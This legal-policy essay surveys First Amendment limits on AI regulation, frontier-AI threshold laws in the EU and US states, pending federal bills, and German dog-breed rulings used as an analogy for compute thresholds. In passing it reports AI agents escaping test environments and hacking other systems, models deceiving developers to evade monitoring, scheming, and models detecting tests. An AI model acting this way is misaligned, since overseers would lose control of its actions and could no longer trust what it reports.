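The public evidence showed that TikTok collected a great deal of data, possibly including users' locations, private messages and phone contacts, and that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand data over. It also showed that China had spent years building large datasets on Americans for its intelligence services. It did not show that China had used TikTok to obtain Americans' data. The government also submitted classified evidence, but the court did not use it.

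TikTok argued that China was unlikely to get the data through TikTok because it had better sources, but did not seriously dispute what China could do with the data. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) answered that judges must give "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, since legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists. Congress needed only to have drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China "has not yet leveraged" its relationship with ByteDance. The justices were especially reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, where information is hard to obtain.

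Congress therefore needs far less evidence to legislate against a future harm than the claimants in *Clapper* needed to sue over one.

In the TikTok case, the government still had evidence of more than capability. It could name the adversary, point to its legal power over the company and describe a long record of similar conduct. The case for restricting an AI model would usually rest more heavily on capability, since an evaluation does not show who would misuse the model. But under the deferential TikTok standard, it could be enough for the government to cite groups that have tried to make biological weapons, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s.

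#### Alternatives and limits

TikTok proposed milder measures, including warnings to users, limits on sharing data and the security agreement it had offered. Under intermediate scrutiny, Congress did not have to choose any of them. The court also stressed that the ban was conditional, because ByteDance could end it by selling TikTok's American business.

Gorsuch examined the alternatives more closely. He reasoned that warnings would not protect people who had never used TikTok but whose details were in a user's contact list. Criminal penalties would not deter Chinese agents, and the software might be too large and complex for investigators to detect violations. His analysis resembles the necessity step of the German proportionality test.

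The court warned that its ruling was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need a separate analysis. It had heard the argument only a week before it ruled. Sharp (2026) criticises the decision as part of a long pattern of deference that includes *Korematsu*, the 1944 ruling that accepted the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. She argues that courts should apply the strictest scrutiny when a government invokes national security. Later events lend her scepticism some support. President Trump repeatedly suspended enforcement of the law, and TikTok's American business eventually passed to a joint venture with majority-American ownership. The executive branch evidently did not think the danger required closing the app at once.

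Judges' deference also depends heavily on how they classify a law. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. California relied on the same line of cases about legislative predictions, but the court held that those cases apply only to laws that are neutral about content. Because this law targeted violent content, the state had to prove a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and its studies showed only a correlation. Either standard of evidence could apply to a law on AI models, depending on whether judges see it as regulating a product's functions or the content of its output.

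Courts can apply even the stricter standard more leniently when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even for Americans who only wanted to teach them how to settle disputes peacefully. The court accepted the government's prediction that such help would free resources for violence. But the ban covered only help that people knowingly gave to designated groups, not independent publication.

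### Whether a model's answers are speech

Scholars disagree about how these precedents apply to AI. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment probably protects what AI models produce because of the rights of the companies and users involved, though the models have no rights of their own. Companies train models to answer in certain ways, so some outputs may count as the company's speech. Users have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and to use a model to help them write. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson consider the users' rights the more important reason.

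Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that an output is nobody's protected speech. A video game can tell its designer's story, but developers build a language model to discuss nearly everything, including subjects they know nothing about and opinions they would reject. Users don't express themselves through the answer either, since they usually want something they had not thought of. On this view, developers don't speak through a model, just as parents don't speak through their child. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, worries that courts applying strict scrutiny would strike down the laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe.

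Atkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because models lack any intention to communicate. They also argue that a model is not code in the sense of *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* develops this point about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. These numbers come from automated training rather than a human author, and no human can read them as a message. The article defended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to rule out certain catastrophic capabilities or take precautions. The article compares it to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even if it keeps protesters from burning an effigy. It concedes that a state could go too far, for instance by setting safety standards it knew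 nobody could meet, or by forbidding models to criticise the government.

The two sides are closer than the title of Salib's article suggests. Salib accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in hearing what a model produces and in using the model as a tool for their own speech, but thinks courts should protect these interests less strictly. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how strong a listener's right is when the speaker has none, and the precedents conflict. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1972 it let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors wanted to hear in person, requiring only a legitimate and genuine reason.

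The argument that nobody speaks through a model is stronger for weights than for answers. People distribute weights, as they did DeCSS, mainly for what a computer can do with them. But developers work hard on how a model answers, including what it refuses to discuss, and a court could regard some of these choices as editorial. Even then, a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons is hardly expressing itself when the model answers one anyway.

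Few judges have addressed whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a claim that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to a teenager's suicide. At that early stage, the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision.

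The classification would matter more for a rule on what a model may tell people than for a duty to test the model or secure its weights against theft. Requiring a licence to release a model would also raise the problem of prior restraint.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Two appeals by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, may produce the first appellate rulings on these questions. One concerns a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make a photo of a clothed person look like a nude. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. The state said it was responding to a "staggering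 amount" of child sexual abuse material from products such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. The company says Grok Imagine has rigorous protections against such images.

The law applies to companies that provide a capability, whether or not they are at fault. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that a company could owe up to $500,000 for each "access, download, or use", and criticises the law for covering even people who edit photos of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but opposed the final one. It believes the First Amendment protects creating such technology, although it recognises the damage the images can do.

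The trial judge, Donovan Frank, twice refused to block the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. On 31 July he noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law to ask for an emergency order. In September he found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his view that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state".

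On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban while it considers xAI's appeal. *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The suspension probably means the judges take xAI's arguments seriously, but the order doesn't show which ones. The appeal was still under review on 4 November, according to Kosseff's *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026).

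Kosseff thinks the case may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a city could not punish booksellers for stocking an obscene book if they did not know what was in it, because booksellers facing that risk would sell only books they had inspected. xAI similarly argues that the law leaves it no practical choice but to restrict its image-editing features generally. If the Eighth Circuit agrees, states in its region would struggle to hold developers strictly liable for expressive material that users create, though they could still punish a company that knowingly ignored the problem.

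The court may also decide whether a law targets content when the only function it forbids in a tool is making a certain kind of picture. If the court finds that it does, strict scrutiny would apply, and a state that forbade models to explain how to make weapons might face the same test. The ruling would offer less guidance on how much evidence a state needs before any harm occurs, because Minnesota acted after people had already made and spread many such images.

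### California's training-data law

The other appeal concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train each system but does not forbid anything. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources of the data, whether they contain copyrighted material and when the developer collected them. The law has applied to both small and large companies since 1 January 2026.

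xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak and wants strict scrutiny. It also says that the summary would give away trade secrets, which would amount to taking its property without compensation. California exempts some security and military systems, and Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company regards this as discrimination between viewpoints. The state replies that the summaries are factual product information, that they can stay general, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

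On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. He therefore treated them as probably commercial speech, which courts protect less strongly, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, and Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

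The appeal formally concerns only whether to suspend the law until the trial court decides the case. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would guide courts across the western states, including California, where many leading AI companies are based. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could also strike down other disclosure requirements. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports transparency because a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems.

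A ruling for California would not necessarily uphold every kind of disclosure requirement. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with Musk's social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The court thought such reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

Business groups challenged California's climate disclosure laws under the First Amendment. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the state from requiring companies to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, but let it require reports of emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If courts apply the same distinction to AI, a state could more easily require a developer to publish facts about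 its training data than to publish its estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

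## What capability-threshold rules for frontier AI require

AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging, applies to developers of every size. Laws meant to prevent catastrophes cover far fewer companies because they apply only to models above a threshold. Their thresholds are similar, but their requirements range from publishing a document to not training the model at all.

### Four kinds of rule

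Under a disclosure duty, the developer in the earlier example, whose new model seems able to help a novice make a biological weapon, may still release the model. It must first tell the public or an authority what it knows about the danger and how it plans to deal with it.

Under a testing and mitigation duty, the developer must look for dangerous abilities in its model and reduce the danger, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. The developer decides when it has done enough, and an authority that disagrees has to intervene.

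A release permit reverses this default. The developer must withhold the model until an authority, or a body acting for it, approves its release. If officials do nothing, the model stays off the market.

A ban on training forbids building a model at all, or building it before a certain date or beyond a certain size. Lawmakers have no finished model to test, so they have to rely on what earlier models could do and on forecasts about the next one.

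Real laws mix these elements. Several let officials stop a single dangerous model in an emergency. This is less restrictive than requiring a permit, because release stays lawful until officials act. The classification below is therefore based on what a law ordinarily requires of developers.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires testing and mitigation for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that depends on "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a company releases a better model.

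The Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A developer using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would reach this threshold in about 29 days. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that the total also includes later fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate artificial training data. About twenty-five models had passed the threshold by 2025.

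A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses none. For example, it might show that inefficient training left the model far less capable than the leading models. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply.

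The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (weights), the size and quality of the training data, the computing power used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also considers test results, how autonomously the model works, and how many people use it. The Act presumes a large market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Carey objects that the Act does not explain how to weigh these criteria against each other. The Commission may also change the criteria and the compute threshold without a new vote on the Act.

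Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers who follow it must examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

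These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

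#### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, or to models built solely for scientific research. EU law therefore mostly regulates releasing a model or using it to provide a service, rather than training one.

Recent incidents have made the limits of this exemption important. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

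The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think it protects the companies because the agents were still in testing, but the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agent reached somebody else's computers. The companies could answer that real-world tests are planned trials outside the laboratory, not accidents. The exemption would also matter less if an agent ran on a model that was already on sale, because the developer must assess and mitigate the risks of such a model anyway.

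### Does "systemic risk" mean anything definite?

Carey argues that the AI Act turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without resolving it. "Systemic risk" comes from finance, where it describes a failure that spreads from one institution to the rest, and regulators can study real cases such as the 2008 crisis. The Act uses it for possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, most of which nobody has yet observed. A developer whose training run passes 10^25 operations learns that its model is in the category, but not which danger justified the classification.

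Carey also expects the law to lag behind, because it measures new models against old ones and officials can revise the threshold only after the technology has changed. He compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which let small fish escape to protect stocks. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish instead.

Carey's strongest point is that the Act leaves much of the decision about what the category contains to the Code of Practice, which developers helped to draft, and then to each developer's own risk assessment. He expects engineers to favour risks they can measure, and notes that a draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers might merely consider. He also complains that the Act regulates models closely but many of the products built on them only lightly, although people mostly encounter models through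 products. He still thinks regulation is essential.

The best reply is that the uncertainty existed before the law, and fixing the details in a statute would not have removed it. In the Kalkar case, the Federal Constitutional Court let parliament tie reactor safety to existing scientific knowledge because rigid rules would have made reactors less safe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues similarly for starting with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The duties are also more definite than the category. A developer can count operations and knows when to notify the Commission, and the finished Code names four risks that the developer must examine.

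This answers the complaint that the category has no content, but not the complaint about who decides what belongs in it. At Kalkar, a public authority applied the scientific standard to somebody else's reactor, whereas under the AI Act a developer first applies it to its own model. Carey wrote a year before the Commission could enforce the Act. Developers will have less control over what counts as a systemic risk if the Commission now evaluates models itself, but his criticism will still hold if it mostly reads their reports.

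### California, New York and Illinois

American states have so far chosen disclosure rules. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a paper on the bill that followed it. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom still wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

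A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the total includes operations used for later modifications as well as the original training. The imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach that total. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

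A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

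The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder.

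The law uses computing power to determine which models it covers, and these figures to set what the safety framework has to address. The words "single incident" leave a gap. If a model helped a thousand unconnected thieves steal $2 million each, it would contribute to $2 billion in losses, but no single theft would come near the limit.

SB 53 counts as a disclosure duty because the developer writes the framework that it must follow. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model, but if it publishes a strict one, the state can enforce it.

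New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's text. After amendments in 2026, it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same definition of catastrophe. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third law, S.B. 315, and AEI groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

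The state laws' reporting duties are less preventive than they seem, because their definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts them with an earlier draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, which would have made developers report some incidents in which nobody had come to harm. However, the state laws also require developers to report a model that deceives them in order to evade their controls or monitoring, which the federal draft did not. The federal draft also dropped the words "single incident", so it would have covered harm that adds up across many separate incidents.

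*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. The newest proposals in Congress go well beyond requiring such frameworks.

### A voluntary framework that works like a permit

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The framework concerns "covered frontier models", which *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes as general-purpose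 models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That description is not a definition from the order, but it is almost the same as the EU's "high-impact capabilities". The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and has refused to publish it.

On paper, the order creates no duty. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The wider release went ahead only after the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank concludes that the United States now has a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized.

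The order belongs with the release permits because that term fairly describes how these two companies had to behave. But a developer cannot look up what it must do to obtain approval, as it could under an ordinary licensing law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", has since also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

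### The bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from 2025, would create a testing duty that comes close to a permit requirement, although developers would only have to take part in the tests, not pass them, before releasing a model. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights if asked. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start the tests. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would check for signs of dangers such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

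Three more recent proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable political shift.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Its July version covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California does: harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

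The July version imposes more duties on larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, explains that every covered developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A third tier covers even larger developers. The government could issue an emergency order against a dangerous model, subject to a hearing and court review. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day.

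Trahan's revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards. Auditors would make it harder for developers to misreport what they do, but the government would not normally specify how safe a model must be. The bill is therefore best classed as a disclosure requirement with emergency powers to intervene.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes the bill the clearest release permit among the proposals. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The main change for developers would be that a statute sets out the procedure.

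#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, are collecting comments on it. The bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

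The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, so the rule would apply earlier than most of the EU's duties do. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

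This is a duty to test and mitigate, with a government veto. It is close to a permit, but a release can go ahead unless the Secretary blocks it, whereas under the MONITOR Act a release would be unlawful until somebody approved it. The difference may be small in practice if companies wait for a sign that the evaluators are satisfied.

The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

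### Limits on training

None of the laws in force described here forbids training a model. One clause of the SAFE AI Act could come close, by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which would presumably include computing power. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors.

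Such limits are usually called pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. Their main concern is human extinction and similar disasters. They answer the objection that China would overtake the United States by arguing that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to copy or steal from.

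California may consider such limits before Congress does. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. The same day, state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the computing power that large developers may use to build more capable systems. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports, open to independent checks, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

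A compute cap requires a developer to stop training at the limit, even if every test of its existing models has gone well. The compute thresholds in the other laws, set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, impose new duties on the developer but let it continue training.

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Kind | Trigger | Main consequence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and mitigation | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
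| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents; up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | As in California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
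| Illinois S.B. 315 | Disclosure | Frontier models | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Release permit in practice | "Covered frontier models" | Early access for the government, which has also delayed a release | Formally voluntary; framework unpublished |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Testing and mitigation | Above 10^26 operations | Join federal testing before deployment; at least $1 million a day | Bill |
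| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure | Above 10^26 operations, with tiers by size (July version) | Reports, frameworks and audits; emergency orders | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Release permit | Advanced models | Approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing and mitigation; could also limit training | Frontier models | Government testing and binding standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
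| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Ban on training beyond a cap | Large frontier developers | Limit on computing power for more capable systems; monthly reports | Bill |

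## How well thresholds track danger, and how courts treat imprecise ones

Training compute and test scores are only stand-ins for danger, so a law that relies on them will restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. German courts have considered how much of this error a law may contain. Their series of cases concerned laws that used breed to identify dangerous dogs before they bit anyone.

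### Breed as a sign of danger

On 26 June 2000, two crossbred terriers killed a child in a Hamburg school playground. The German states quickly tightened their dog rules, and several treated all dogs of certain breeds as dangerous.

North Rhine-Westphalia also used size. Its ministerial gazette, MBl. NRW. (2000), explains that a large dog can do serious harm simply because of its size or weight, for instance when startled. Anyone with a dog of at least 40 centimetres or 20 kilograms therefore had to be reliable, know how to handle it, insure it and have it microchipped. Owners needed a permit if officials had established that their particular dog was dangerous. The state's later statute, *Hundegesetz für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2002), has separate sections for dangerous dogs, listed breeds and large dogs. Size is at least as crude a measure as training compute, but it triggered only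 duties that a careful owner could meet.

Lower Saxony went further and banned the keeping or breeding of three dog breeds through an ordinance, which the state government could issue without a vote in parliament. On 3 July 2002 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht struck down these rules (case 6 CN 8.01). It found that the scientific evidence did not allow anyone to infer from a dog's breed alone that it was dangerous. The state therefore had only a suspicion, whereas an ordinance under general police law requires an abstract danger. Restricting people because of a suspicion is a precaution, and the court held that parliament must decide on such precautions in a specific statute. In December the court also struck down similar rules in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Schleswig-Holstein, as Kopp, Goldmann and colleagues (2003) recount in *Praktische Auswirkungen des Gesetzes zur Bekämpfung gefährlicher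 Hunde*, a set of parliamentary questions.

### The import ban

The federal parliament had already passed its own statute, which from April 2001 banned imports of pit bulls, American Staffordshire terriers, Staffordshire bull terriers and bull terriers. Breeders and owners complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). According to the BVerfG (2004), both sides at the hearing agreed that breed alone does not show whether a particular dog is dangerous. That also depends on how people have trained and kept the dog, on the situation and above all on the owner.

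The judges still upheld the import ban. They reasoned that parliament may act against a harm that requires several factors to coincide, if they are sufficiently likely to do so. Parliament needed enough indications that these breeds could be especially dangerous in combination with other factors. The same reasoning helps a legislator who regulates AI models, because a model can contribute to a biological attack only if someone wants to carry one out and can obtain the materials.

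The evidence was modest, and nobody kept reliable statistics on bites or knew exactly how many dogs of each breed there were. In a survey covering 1991 to 1995, 93 cities reported which dogs had forced officials to step in. Pit bulls were involved in the most biting incidents relative to their estimated numbers, although they ranked only fourth in total interventions, far behind German shepherds. In Brandenburg in 2000, the four breeds came to notice for biting eight times as often as other dogs, again relative to their estimated population. The BVerfG accepted these figures, together with the scientific literature, because lives were at stake and parliament's assessment was not obviously wrong.

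AI regulators can estimate how many models exceed a compute threshold, but they have no equivalent of the bites for the catastrophes these laws aim to prevent.

The complainants argued that officials could test each dog's temperament instead. Experts told the court that a test shows only how a dog behaves in one stressful situation, and that an owner could hide its aggression with drugs. Parliament therefore did not have to treat testing as an equally effective alternative. Developers will make a similar argument if a law restricts a model that has passed every safety test. Legislators could answer that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that users can remove safeguards from models they download.

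Bremen's higher administrative court, the Oberverwaltungsgericht Bremen, had been more generous in September 2000. A lawyer whose Spanish mastiff had achieved the best possible result in a temperament test challenged a rule that covered its breed. The court provisionally suspended the rule for dogs that officials had found capable of social behaviour. The EU's AI Act is closer to this solution, because developers can rebut the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

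The burden also mattered. The import ban did not stop breeders from practising their trade, since they could still breed other dogs. Austria's Constitutional Court likewise accepted a list of breeds in VfGH (2011), where owners of listed dogs only had to leash and muzzle them in public. Neither ruling shows that a stand-in for danger as imprecise as breed could justify putting people out of business.

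### The duty to monitor and revise

The BVerfG approved the law on the condition that parliament keep watching the evidence, because so much about the causes of aggression was still uncertain. In particular, parliament had to examine the biting behaviour of the listed breeds more closely than before. If the evidence did not fully confirm parliament's forecast, parliament would have to change the law.

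The judges derived a similar duty from the right to equal treatment. If other breeds turned out to bite about as often relative to their numbers, Parliament would have to repeal the ban or extend it to those breeds.

A legislature may therefore start with an imprecise trigger, but in Germany it must correct the errors that later evidence reveals. Evidence that most models above a compute threshold are harmless would be a reason to narrow the rule. If smaller models became just as dangerous, the legislature would have to extend the rule to them or explain why it treats them differently. Legislators outside Germany don't have this duty, although the EU's ban on virginiamycin came with a similar obligation.

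### Whether training compute tracks danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for basing thresholds on the compute used to train a model. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts unseen data. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, which gives them more potential for misuse. Compute is also practical to regulate. Companies that rent out chips can help verify how much a developer used, and a developer who uses less to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker model. Large training runs are expensive, so a threshold also spares small firms.

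Heim and Koessler do not believe that a particular number of operations separates safe models from dangerous ones. They recommend using the threshold as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the authorities and test their models. The test results would help determine the safeguards. Regulators could demand some safeguards as a precaution as soon as a model passes the threshold, but should be able to remove them if they prove unnecessary. The German court required something similar of parliament in the dog case.

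Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Better data and training methods also let small models beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

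The comparison between Aya and BLOOM is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns parameters and general ability. Training compute also depends on how much data a developer uses, and a model that does well on general tests may be of little use to an attacker. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role a threshold can play. Hooker's criticism is strong against a law that forbids a model because of its training compute alone, but much weaker against one that uses compute to decide which models a developer must test.

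#### A growing number of models

Even as a filter, a threshold becomes less useful if nearly every model exceeds it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold. It projects the total computing power available for AI and assumes that developers will keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

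| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

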